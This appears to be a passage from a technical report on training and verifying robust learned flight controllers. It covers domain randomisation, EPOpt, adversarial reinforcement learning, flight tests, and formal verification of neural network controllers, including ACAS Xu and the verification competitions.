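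Patel and colleagues attribute such failures to sets that do not contain the true dynamics. The search for a controller could also be a cause, because their convergence proof assumes that every controller tried during the search stabilises every system in the set, and they know of no efficient way to enforce this. With failure rates this high, neither method would be acceptable for an aircraft without a separate check of each finished controller.

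### Minimax regret and mixed objectives

A designer can also reduce conservatism by changing the objective. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best possible policy for the same conditions, and minimises the largest shortfall. Take two invented policies:

| Policy | Score in calm air | Score in a storm | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 12 | 12 | 40 |

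If these are the only two policies, B is optimal under the worst-case objective, even though it scores 40 points lower than A in calm air and 2 points higher in a storm. Under minimax regret, A is optimal. Minimax regret helps when some conditions are bad for every policy and would otherwise dominate the design. It makes no difference in the two-gain example, because the right gain for a known $b$ always achieves a cost of 1, so the gain with the lowest worst-case cost also has the lowest worst-case regret.

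But regret is a poor measure of safety. If the landing gear breaks at any score below 11, policy A loses the aircraft in a storm, yet its regret is still only 2. Regret is also harder to compute, because the designer has to know the best possible result for every set of conditions. It generally can't be split into single decisions, because the policy used for comparison has to fly the same aircraft for the whole flight.

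A mixed objective weights nominal or average performance by $\lambda$ and worst-case performance by $1-\lambda$. In the fast and slow example, the mixed value of fast is $5 + 4\lambda$ and that of slow is $7 + 0.5\lambda$, so fast is the better choice when $\lambda$ exceeds 4/7, or about 57%.

Mixing the average and worst case at every step is equivalent to planning for a contamination set. Xu and colleagues show that the worst-case average over that set is $(1-\delta)$ times the nominal average plus $\delta$ times the value of the worst state. The robust Bellman equation can therefore solve the mixed problem with little extra computation, but choosing the weight $\delta$ then means assuming how often the aircraft could jump to its worst state. Mixing the average and worst returns of whole flights avoids this assumption, but the robust Bellman equation can then no longer be used.

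With either form, enough good performance on ordinary flights can outweigh a crash, so a failure that could be catastrophic still needs its own limit.

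## How are controllers trained for hard conditions, and does it work on aircraft?

Aircraft have too many possible states for anyone to solve the robust Bellman equation exactly, so engineers vary the training conditions. Domain randomisation picks new simulator parameters at random for every flight. EPOpt does the same but learns only from the flights that went worst. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a second network to make the controller fail. All three have made policies more robust in simulation, and the adversarial method has done so for a small fixed-wing aircraft. Flight tests of learned controllers are rarer and have covered only a few kinds of variation.

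### Domain randomisation

Training proceeds in four steps:

1. The designer chooses which quantities to vary, such as mass, aerodynamic coefficients and sensor delay, and a probability distribution for each.
2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for each quantity and usually keeps it until the episode ends.
3. The policy flies the episode without receiving these values as inputs.
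4. After a batch of episodes, the training program adjusts the policy to raise the average return over the batch.

The method therefore optimises expected performance, and its result depends heavily on the distribution used in training. In the elevator example, the pitch error follows $x(t+1) = (1.2 - bk)\,x(t)$ and the elevator strength $b$ is between 0.5 and 2. If training draws $b$ uniformly from that range, the gain with the lowest average cost over ten steps is 0.89. Its worst-case cost is 2.32, not far above the lowest achievable, 2.07, which a gain of 0.96 gives. If training instead draws $b$ from a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at the same limits, the best gain is about 1.15. With that gain, the error diverges at $b = 2$, which is within the training range.

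A designer who wants robustness can train the controller on extreme conditions far more often than they occur in service and accept slightly worse performance in ordinary ones.

Random sampling is less likely to produce a combination of extremes than a single one. If a simulator draws ten quantities independently and uniformly, the chance that all ten fall in the most harmful tenth of their ranges is one in 10 billion, so a training run will almost certainly not include such an aircraft.

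### EPOpt: learning from the worst episodes

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) changed the last step by updating the policy using only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. In each round of the experiments, the program drew 240 sets of parameters, ran one episode with each and ranked the episodes by return. At $\alpha = 10\%$, it then updated the policy using the 24 episodes with the lowest returns. This method approximately maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the return.

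Learning was unstable if $\alpha$ was small from the start. Updates based only on bad episodes mostly discourage actions, which limits the exploration a new policy needs to find good actions. The team therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and only the worst fraction for the next 100.

They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Its torso mass varied from 3 to 9 around a mean of 6, and ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia varied too. The returns over a grid of these parameters were:

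| Episodes used for updates | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| All (domain randomisation) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| All, with parameters fixed at their means | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |

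Varying the parameters produced most of the improvement in the mean. Training on only the worst 10% of episodes then lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Using the worst 5% instead reduced both the mean and the 10th percentile and barely changed the 5th percentile. Using the worst half gave poorer low percentiles than using all episodes, which may just be variation between training runs.

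A return above about 2,500 roughly means that the robot hopped forward for the whole episode without falling. By that standard, even the best policies in the table failed in more than 5% of the tests. This was a large improvement for a research robot in 2016, but no aircraft could operate with that failure rate.

Rare conditions also have little influence on EPOpt. The last 100 rounds contain 24,000 episodes, so a combination with a one in 10,000 chance of being drawn appears only two or three times. With the bell-curve distribution in the elevator example, training on the worst 10% still gives a gain above 1.1, because almost no draws come near $b = 2$. With the uniform distribution, training on the worst 10% raises the gain from 0.89 to 0.93 and lowers the worst cost from 2.32 to 2.17. In this example, the choice of distribution matters much more than the choice of $\alpha$.

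Another weakness is that EPOpt ranks single episodes. An episode can land in the worst 10% because of an unlucky starting position, even if the aircraft or robot it simulates is easy to control.

The policies tolerated some errors that training left out. When Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 in training and varied only the other parameters, the policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when they also varied the mass in training.

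EPOpt needs many simulations because at $\alpha = 10\%$ it discards 90% of the episodes it runs. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran, 2019) describes a method that first runs 24 test episodes and fits a curve to predict the return from the parameters. It then simulates only the 24 parameter sets with the lowest predicted returns out of 240 candidates. This takes 48 episodes per round instead of 240, and the policies came close to or exceeded EPOpt's best published performance in all but one of the paper's comparisons. The method relies on returns changing smoothly with the parameters, and a smooth curve fitted to 24 points could easily miss a narrow range of conditions in which the policy fails.

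### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Both methods need a list of the parameters that might be wrong. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argued in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can list them all. They proposed treating errors in the model as extra forces, an idea they took from H-infinity control.

A second network, the adversary, chooses these forces. It observes the same state as the controller at every step, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. Training alternates between the two:

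1. Hold the adversary fixed and update the controller for a number of rounds.
2. Hold the controller fixed and update the adversary for a number of rounds.
3. Repeat.

The adversary has to keep learning because a controller can overfit to a fixed opponent. A stronger adversary makes the controller train on worse cases, much as a smaller $\alpha$ does. But the designer has to limit the adversary's strength, because the controller learns nothing useful if the adversary can always prevent success.

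Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, with and without an adversary, on five simulated tasks. These are the returns of the best policy for each task when no adversary was acting:

| Task | Trained without adversary | Trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running (half-cheetah) | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimming | 358 | 354 |
| Hopping | 3,614 | 3,590 |
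| Walking | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Under ordinary conditions, training with an adversary improved two of the five results and lowered the others little, if at all. Policies trained this way also performed better when tested with different robot masses or ground friction, although training had used only one value of each. No policy can score higher under ordinary conditions than one that maximises the ordinary return, so the two improvements indicate that ordinary training had not found the best policy.

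Later results have been less consistent. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* compared several methods on similar tasks after 1.5 million training steps. With unchanged physics, ordinary proximal policy optimisation averaged 2,999 on the hopping robot, proximal policy optimisation with domain randomisation averaged 2,316, and a method that maximises the return under the worst parameters averaged only 362. On the running robot, the same three methods averaged 2,408, 2,429 and 3,117. Several of these averages have standard errors of 400 to 600, so only the largest differences are reliable. The paper's new method, which uses a generative model to produce low-return training episodes, had the best average of the robust methods on the hopping robot and of all methods on the running robot.

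### Why alternating training can fail to converge

In the elevator example, training can cycle if the controller and the adversary each optimise fully against the other's latest choice. The controller starts with $k = 1.2$, which is ideal for $b = 1$. The adversary picks $b = 2$, which makes the error diverge, so the controller switches to $k = 0.6$, the ideal gain for $b = 2$. The adversary then picks $b = 0.5$, the controller switches to $k = 2.4$, and the adversary goes back to $b = 2$. The gain keeps alternating between 0.6 and 2.4 and never reaches 0.96. Longer training would not make this controller safe, because the gain would keep returning to 2.4, where $b = 2$ multiplies the error by −3.6 at each step.

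Smaller steps help. If the adversary finds the worst $b$ after every small change in the gain, it picks $b = 2$ when the gain is above 0.96 and $b = 0.5$ when it is below, so each update moves the gain back towards 0.96.

Another remedy is to train against a mixture of the adversary's choices. If $b$ is 2 in one episode out of five and 0.5 in the other four, the gain with the lowest average cost is exactly 0.96. In this example, adversarial training can be seen as a search for the distribution that would make domain randomisation give the worst-case answer.

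Neural networks add further problems, because neither the controller nor the adversary finds its exact best response and each has to learn while the other changes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a TU Delft master's thesis by Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha (2026), summarises a 2020 analysis by Zhang and colleagues of the case with a linear plant and a quadratic cost. They found that alternating updates can produce a controller that destabilises the plant if the initial controller is not already robustly stable against the adversary. Their remedy, which resembles the small steps above, solves for the adversary's best response to the current controller in an inner loop, then improves the controller in an outer loop. This method provably converges and keeps the control loop stable throughout training, but it needs a robustly stable controller to start with, and the proof doesn't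 cover neural networks flying nonlinear aircraft.

### Adversarial training for a fixed-wing aircraft

Marquis and colleagues applied adversarial training to path-following in October 2025. Their simulated aircraft weighs 4.9 kg, has a wingspan of 2.12 metres and is based on a model Cessna 150. It flies figure-eight paths that combine straight segments with level, climbing and descending turns.

The adversary changes six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine the force along each of the three axes and the moment about each. At every step, it observes the aircraft's tracking error and the changes it is currently making, then adjusts those changes within limits on their size and rate. Steady wind, turbulence, sensor noise and command delay remain random.

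In each round of training, the controller flew 16,384 steps and updated its policy, and then the adversary did the same. Over 500 rounds, the controller trained on about 91 hours of simulated flight. For comparison, the team trained other controllers with random changes to the coefficients, within the same limits. They trained four policies for each combination of method and training length, and tested every policy in 1,000 trials:

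| Coefficient changes in training | Rounds | Mean path error | Maximum path error | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m | 6.67 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m | 5.16 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m | 5.56 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m | 5.01 |

Adversarial training gave the worst results after 100 rounds, but after 500 rounds it had reduced the maximum error by 27% compared with random variation. Marquis and colleagues think that the policies had not converged by round 100 because they had to learn the task while the adversary was also learning. A team that stopped then could have concluded that adversarial training makes controllers less robust.

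Four policies per setting is a small sample, but at 500 rounds every adversarially trained policy had a lower average maximum error (5.78 to 6.76 metres) than any of the others (7.25 to 10.65 metres). If the training method made no difference, the chance of this result would be one in 70.

The team also trained a new policy for 1,000 rounds and compared it with a model-based controller, which they had designed from the aircraft's equations:

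| Controller | Coefficient changes in test | Mean path error | Maximum path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Random | 2.29 m | 6.50 m |
| Model-based | Random | 4.98 m | 9.90 m |
| Learned | Adversarial | 2.77 m | 8.02 m |
| Model-based | Adversarial | 5.96 m | 12.12 m |

The learned policy's maximum error was about a third lower than the model-based controller's in both tests, and it used slightly less control effort. Its commands rarely reached the actuators' limits, whereas the model-based controller's rudder was at its limit about 2% of the time in some cases. Marquis and colleagues warn against generalising from this comparison, since either controller might do better with different tuning.

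The "maximum path error" is the largest error in each trial, averaged over all the trials, so none of these figures is a worst case. On individual flights, even the policies with the 6.46-metre average had errors of up to about 15 metres, and the other groups occasionally reached 25 metres.

The adversary is also a learned network, so it may miss the most damaging changes. It learns to reduce the total reward, which is different from causing the largest single error or a crash. The team compared the training methods using an adversary trained against a separate model-based controller, so that it would not favour any of the learned policies. This makes the comparison fair, but an adversary trained against a particular policy would probably find conditions that are worse for that policy.

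In an example flight, the adversary mostly kept the coefficients at their permitted limits and began to oscillate them as the aircraft left a turn. This suggests that tests should include both constant extreme values and extreme values that change at difficult moments.

The adversary could not change the aircraft's mass, centre of gravity or delays, and the experiments were all in simulation. Marquis and colleagues leave flight tests and other kinds of uncertainty to future work.

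### Risk-averse training on a simulated Citation

In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) of TU Delft tried to make a policy cautious without changing the aircraft. Their learned controller flew a simulated Cessna Citation II, tracking pitch and roll targets while keeping sideslip near zero.

Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the average return after each action. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the whole range of possible returns, so training can give more weight to the bad ones. The Delft team used a weighting that replaces the median return with the 31st percentile and shifts the other percentiles down in a similar way. If the returns follow a bell curve, an action's score is its mean return minus half a standard deviation. This is mild caution,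 since scoring an action by the average of its worst 5% of returns would subtract about two standard deviations.

The team trained ten policies of each kind, for 250 episodes of 30 seconds each:

| Training | Average return | Standard deviation | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic | −149 | 177 | 12.5 |
| Distributional critic, neutral | −122 | 32 | 12.4 |
| Distributional critic, risk-averse | −118 | 31 | 12.0 |

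The distributional critic made the results much more consistent, with or without risk-averse training. The differences in average return were not statistically significant, but risk-averse training significantly reduced the tracking error, by 4% compared with the ordinary critic.

The advantage of the risk-averse policy was clearer near the stall. The team commanded a steep climb and then, after 60 seconds, a pitch angle of 45 degrees, which the aircraft could not hold without stalling. The neutral policy kept pulling up, began to oscillate and lost altitude. The risk-averse policy held the angle of attack at 10 degrees and continued to climb, but with a larger tracking error and a lower reward.

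This is the behaviour a pilot would want, and the reward contained no explicit stall penalty. But the result comes from one manoeuvre on one aircraft model with perfect sensors. The policy avoided conditions in which the critic predicted widely varying returns. If the simulator misrepresents how the aircraft behaves in some condition, the critic can predict a narrow range of returns there and still be wrong.

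### Learning a new controller after a fault

The June 2026 Delft thesis addresses control after a fault has occurred. It rejects adversarial training as too unstable during learning for use in flight, and instead uses reinforcement learning to find an H-infinity controller from flight data, without a model of the damaged aircraft.

H-infinity control can also be written as a game between a controller and an adversary. The controller chooses the command $u$ and the adversary chooses the disturbance $w$:

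$$\min_u\max_w \int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u - g^2\, w^\top w\right)dt.$$

Here $x$ is the aircraft's state, and $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties on errors and control effort. The last term penalizes the adversary for strong disturbances, and $g$ is the permitted amplification. If the aircraft's dynamics are linear and $g$ is large enough, each side's best choice is the state multiplied by a fixed gain matrix, with $u = -Kx$ for the controller and $w = Lx$ for the adversary. An engineer with a model of the aircraft can calculate $K$ directly.

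Without a model, the program starts from a controller that keeps the aircraft stable and adds small test signals to the controller's commands and to the disturbance. It records how the state responds, fits new values of $K$ and $L$ to the recording by least squares, and repeats until the values stop changing. One version reuses a single recording for all the updates, while the other makes a new recording with each updated controller.

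Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha tested this on a linear model of an F-16's fast pitch motion after the elevator lost half its effectiveness. Within 15 seconds, the controller's gains converged to those an engineer would have calculated with full knowledge of the fault.

The method works only if the old controller keeps the damaged aircraft stable while the program collects data. The test signals have to be strong enough to reveal how the aircraft now responds, but weak enough not to endanger it, and choosing them may require some knowledge of the aircraft. The program can apply any disturbance in a simulator, but in real flight it would have to measure gusts or imitate them.

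### A learned correction on top of a conventional controller

In September 2026, Raguse and colleagues presented a design that learns before flight how to adapt, then adapts in the air. A conventional controller calculates the control-surface deflections that would produce the desired motion if the aircraft model were exact. The learned part maintains twelve estimates, four per axis, of how the real aircraft differs from the model, and uses them to correct the commands. The learned policy sets how fast each estimate changes, and fixed limits keep the estimates from drifting too far.

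The policy's inputs include the current observation and the three before it. Training used domain randomisation for 130 million steps, or about 30 days of simulated flight at 0.02 seconds per step.

The published test is a single simulated flight with changes in heading, altitude and speed. The conventional controller alone did not track pitch accurately and exceeded the 30-degree bank limit. With the learned correction and a safety filter, which alters commands that would break a limit, the aircraft tracked its targets accurately except when the filter intervened.

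The flight also exposed a risk in combining the learned policy with the filter. Without a correction, the policy compensated for the filter's interventions as if they were further errors in the aircraft model, until its estimates reached their limits. Raguse and colleagues prevented this by feeding every intervention into the reference model, so that the interventions no longer registered as errors.

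The design assumes that the control surfaces can counteract every model error. A jammed surface could violate this assumption. One flight also can't show how performance varies over the randomised range, so the evidence is much more limited than that from the thousands of trials by Marquis and colleagues.

### What flight tests have covered

On real aircraft, learned controllers have faced a narrower range of conditions than in simulation:

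| Aircraft | Type of controller | Variation in flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna Citation II | Learned in flight | No initial model, and flaps extended up to 40 degrees | 5 failures in 21 trials, none in the last 11 |
| Modified F-15 | Neural network that adapted in flight | Structural damage and control-surface faults | Better pitch control with damage, but occasional roll oscillations with surface faults |
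| Fixed-wing interceptor drone | Frozen network | Manoeuvring targets | Successful interceptions |
| Camera-guided quadcopter | Frozen network | Gaps moving at different speeds and over different distances | 8 successes in 10 flights |

The Citation tests, by Konatala and colleagues from TU Delft and the German Aerospace Center, are the closest to airline conditions because the aircraft is in the class covered by the certification rules for large aeroplanes. However, the tests did not include a large fault, and eleven successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of over 20%.

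Other tests have used small fixed-wing drones. Raguse and colleagues cite field experiments with a learned attitude controller. The Delft thesis describes a 2020 flight test by Shukla and colleagues in which a conventional controller took over whenever the learned one seemed about to take the aircraft into an unsafe region.

As far as these results show, nobody has tested a learned controller on a real aircraft at the extremes of a stated uncertainty set, with mass, centre of gravity and delay each at their limits. Some of this would be practical on a drone. A team could load it to its forward and aft centre-of-gravity limits, add delay in software and reduce the elevator's travel, then compare policies trained with and without an adversary. This would show whether the advantage Marquis and colleagues found in simulation carries over to real flight.

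### Robustness before flight or adaptation during it

A robust controller with fixed weights works immediately after a fault, but its weights have to be a compromise across all the ways the aircraft might behave. In the elevator example, the fixed gain of 0.96 removes 28% of the error per step if the elevator drops to half strength, so reducing the error to a tenth of its original size takes about seven steps. A controller that has correctly identified the fault can switch to a gain of 2.4 and remove the whole error in one step.

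Adaptation does worse than a fixed gain if the aircraft changes again. If the elevator returns to full strength while the adapted gain is still 2.4, the error grows by 20% and changes sign at every step. The fixed gain remains stable throughout.

Identification also takes time. The Citation's controller needed 20 to 25 seconds to build its first model, and the method in the Delft thesis needed up to 15 seconds. At 50 commands per second, 15 seconds is 750 steps, enough for an error that grows by 1% per step to become more than 1,700 times larger. Neither method could rescue an aircraft from a fault in the landing flare unless the existing controller could already keep it stable.

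Adaptation therefore depends on a robust fixed controller, which has to keep the aircraft safe across the whole uncertainty set, including sudden faults. Adaptation can then restore some of the performance lost to conservative design. Raguse and colleagues' design has this structure, although their test doesn't show how robust the conventional part is on its own.

Engineers can also adapt the controller between flights. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried a version of this in simulation, treating one simulated hopping robot as the real machine. After each episode on that robot, their program gave more weight to the simulator parameters that best explained the recorded motion and retrained the policy with EPOpt. The training distribution initially gave the true parameters very low probability. After five episodes of data, the robot could hop for a whole episode without falling, and after eleven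 it had a good policy. Ordinary training directly on the "real" robot would have needed more than 20,000 episodes.

On an aircraft, this would let engineers test each updated policy on the ground and freeze it before take-off. It would suit slow changes such as wear, and errors present in the model from the start. The first flights would still use a policy trained on the wrong distribution, so that policy would have to be robust enough to bring the aircraft back with the data.

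## Can the worst case be proved for a neural network controller?

Robust training can improve a policy's worst flights but, unlike a proof, it doesn't show how bad the worst flight could still be. For small networks and simplified vehicles, software can now prove that every flight from a range of starting states stays safe. These proofs cover a few seconds of flight or a limited region of states, with at most twelve state variables and almost no variation in the vehicle. They are far from covering an airliner across its full range of masses, centres of gravity and delays, so for real aircraft engineers still depend heavily on searching for failures.

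### How engineers clear a conventional control law

Before a control law flies, engineers must show that it is acceptable throughout the flight envelope, meaning every speed, altitude and load at which the aircraft may fly. They call this clearance. They lay a grid over the envelope, approximate the aircraft by a linear model at each grid point, and check its stability margins. They then repeat the check with the uncertain parameters at different combinations of their limits.

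The number of cases grows quickly. Ten speeds, ten altitudes and ten uncertain parameters that are each either low or high give 102,400 cases. Adding a middle value for each parameter raises this to 5.9 million.

A grid doesn't cover the values between its points. In the elevator example, where each step multiplies the pitch error by $1.2 - bk$, checking the two ends of the range of $b$ is enough because the factor changes linearly with $b$. Many systems don't behave this way. *Integrated modelling of microvibrations induced by Solar Array Drive Mechanism* (2021) analyses how the motor that turns a satellite's solar panels disturbs its pointing. The worst case occurs at a rotor angle of 90 degrees, where one vibration of the gearbox is strongest. An engineer who checked only 0 and 180 degrees would have missed it. Neural networks make this problem harder because their response can bend anywhere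 between two grid points.

For linear models, structured singular value analysis can close the gaps between parameter values. Engineers split the control loop into a known part $M$ and a set of errors $\Delta$, scaled so that each error may range from −1 to 1. The structured singular value is

$$\mu(M)=\frac{1}{\min\{\|\Delta\| : \det(I-M\Delta)=0\}},$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the size of the largest error and the determinant reaches zero when the loop is on the edge of instability. If the loop is stable without errors and $\mu$ is below 1 at every frequency, no permitted combination of errors can destabilise it.

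The elevator example has only one error, so the peak of $\mu$ equals the product from the small-gain test. The peak is 0.72 for a gain of 0.96, which passes, and 1.29 for a gain of 1.2, which fails.

A "structured" analysis accounts for which error affects which axis, which matters when there are several errors. Suppose an elevator error disturbs the roll axis with a strength of 10, and an aileron error disturbs the pitch axis with a strength of 0.01. A disturbance that passes through both is multiplied by only 0.1, so at least one of the errors would have to exceed three times its permitted limit to cause instability. An analysis that ignored this structure would have to use the factor of 10 alone, and would guarantee stability only for errors up to a tenth of their permitted limits.

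Calculating $\mu$ exactly is usually too slow, so software computes an upper and a lower bound. The lower bound comes with a specific combination of parameters that causes instability, and an upper bound below 1 proves that no combination within the limits does. *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) uses this analysis to check whether a drone's control loops stay stable when actuators fail.

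The method has trouble when the same parameter appears many times in the model. *Sub-Structuring Modeling of Large Space Truss Structures for Structure/Control Optimization* (2022) handles this by computing the bounds separately at many values of one such parameter, which again leaves the values in between unchecked. Aircraft engineers face the same gaps in speed and altitude. The standard analysis also assumes a linear loop, so it covers only small motions around one flight condition and leaves out actuators that reach their limits.

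To cover those effects, engineers run the full nonlinear simulation and use an optimisation program to look for the worst combination of parameters and pilot commands. The program can find failures between grid points, but it may miss them.

### Bounding what a network can output

The simplest proof about a neural network takes a range for each sensor reading and calculates limits on the outputs the network could produce within those ranges. It requires only the network's weights, so it doesn't show how the aircraft would behave.

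Take a network with two neurons that gives the elevator command for a pitch error $x$:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad u=-0.96\,h_1+0.96\,h_2.$$

This is the gain of 0.96 written as a network. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, each neuron's value is between 0 and 1, so the command is between −0.96 and 0.96. These limits happen to be exact, but in larger networks the same calculation gives limits that are too wide, because it doesn't account for some neurons being unable to be large at the same time.

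Better tools track how each neuron depends on the input. If the limits are still too wide, the tool splits the problem, for example into $x\ge 0$ and $x<0$. On each side both neurons follow a straight line, so the calculation becomes exact. This approach, called branch and bound, eventually gives a definite answer for networks of this kind, but $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations of "on" and "off".

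### Enclosing every future state

Reachability analysis extends this calculation to the closed loop. Starting from a set of possible states, the software bounds the network's commands, uses the equations of motion to enclose every possible next state, and repeats. If the enclosure never touches an unsafe state, no flight from that starting set can fail within the time analysed. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure may be larger than the set of states the aircraft can reach.

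The two-neuron network shows how fast this excess can grow. With $b = 1$, the next error is $1.2x + u$, which equals $0.24x$. But if the software tracks only the ranges of $x$ (−1 to 1) and $u$ (−0.96 to 0.96), it has to allow for any combination of the two. Its limit on the next error is then 2.16, and after ten steps the limit is about 2,200, while the real error is less than a millionth.

Keeping track of how $u$ depends on $x$ fixes this. A standard linear approximation of the two neurons places the command within 0.48 of $-0.96x$, so the next error is at most 0.72. Each further step shrinks the limit by the same factor, to about 0.04 after ten steps. Splitting the starting range into twenty pieces also helps, and even the crude method then gives a limit of 0.34 after one step.

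The software can cover a range of aircraft by treating an unknown mass or elevator strength as an extra state that never changes. Each extra state adds a dimension to the enclosure and makes it harder to keep tight.

### Finding a quantity that always decreases

A Lyapunov function can prove stability without tracing individual flight paths. It is a function $V$ of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step of the closed loop reduces $V$, the aircraft must approach the target, just as a ball that keeps losing energy must settle at the bottom of a bowl. The proof covers all future time, whereas a reachability proof covers only a fixed period.

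For the elevator example, $V = x^2$ works. With a gain of 0.96, each step reduces $V$ by at least 48% for every $b$ from 0.5 to 2, even if $b$ changes from step to step. With a gain of 1.2 and $b = 2$, each step increases $V$ by 44%.

Actuator limits restrict such proofs to a region around the target. If the elevator command can't exceed 1 and $b = 0.5$, the elevator is too weak to stop an error above 2.5 from growing. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) describes the same limitation in a two-wheeled balancing robot, which no controller can stabilise from every state. The set of states from which the system returns to the target is called the region of attraction.

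To certify part of that region, engineers look for a level $c$ such that $V$ decreases at every state where $V \le c$, except the target. An aircraft that starts in this set can't leave it, because $V$ would have to rise. Checking that $V$ decreases at one state is not enough, since $V$ might increase at the next one.

Nobody has a general formula for $V$ when the controller is a neural network, so researchers often train a second network to represent $V$ and check the result with a solver. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network designs in which $V$ is always positive away from the target, leaving fewer conditions to check. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves that a neural controller can hold an iron ball in mid-air with a magnet. The proof uses a solver over most of the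 region and a linear stability check close to the target.

### ACAS Xu: safe advice and safe flights

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. Its design used a very large lookup table, which researchers proposed compressing into neural networks. An early version of these networks has become the best-known test case for neural network verification.

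There are 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each has five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs that score the possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The standard test has ten properties. For example, if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that checks four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

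Each of these properties covers only a single piece of advice. A network could give reasonable advice at every moment and still cause a collision, for instance by alternating between left and right turns. To rule that out, the proof has to model how both aircraft move.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) gives such proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified systems based on early versions of the real ones. But *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports a failure in the ACAS Xu networks when they were checked in a closed loop. Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to a grid, so the networks could receive only a limited number of inputs, and worked backwards from collisions to see whether any safe starting state led to one.

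Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. Real encounters are messier, so these assumptions would weaken a proof of safety. But they make a proof of failure more convincing, because any realistic set of encounters should also include easy ones.

The details of the requirement matter too. A 2026 competition for closed-loop proofs, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, includes a VerticalCAS problem. The aircraft is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet (about 40 metres) below it, and it must stay more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. Each advisory permits a small range of pilot responses. Two tools agreed on the results:

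| Initial descent rate | Pilot uses the middle response | Pilot uses the worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Violation |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violation | Violation |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violation | Violation |

The networks didn't cause the violations at the highest descent rate, 28.5 feet per second, because no advisory could have met the requirement. Even with the strongest permitted response, an upward acceleration of a third of gravity, the aircraft needs about 38 feet to stop descending, and it has at most 33. The same is true at 25.5 feet per second from the closest starting altitudes. A violation also doesn't mean a collision, because after ten seconds the aircraft are still about 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation.

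### How large a system can the tools handle?

Tools that check a neural network by itself can handle far larger networks than flight control is likely to need. The 2026 competition for these tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main set, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

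Closed-loop proofs are much more limited. The networks in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe have no more than 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Four tools attempted some or all of the twelve problems, including these:

| Problem | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Not proved by any tool |
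| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved only for starting ranges 40% as wide as required |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 5 s | Proved by two tools |
| Simplified aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |

The quadrotor proof is the closest to a real flight problem. The drone's starting position is uncertain by up to 0.4 metres in each direction and its velocity by up to 0.4 metres per second, but every angle and rotation rate starts at exactly zero. One tool proved the result in 33 seconds, while another split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. A third could prove it only for a starting range a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions.

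This drone updates its commands ten times a second, so five seconds is 50 control steps. A controller that issues 50 commands a second would take 15,000 steps during a five-minute approach. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps also make the pole-balancing problem difficult, since each step can loosen the enclosure.

The docking controller was trained by reinforcement learning. Its simulated flights look safe, but the enclosure of its possible states grows too large to prove safety. One tool proved the controller safe when the range of initial speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

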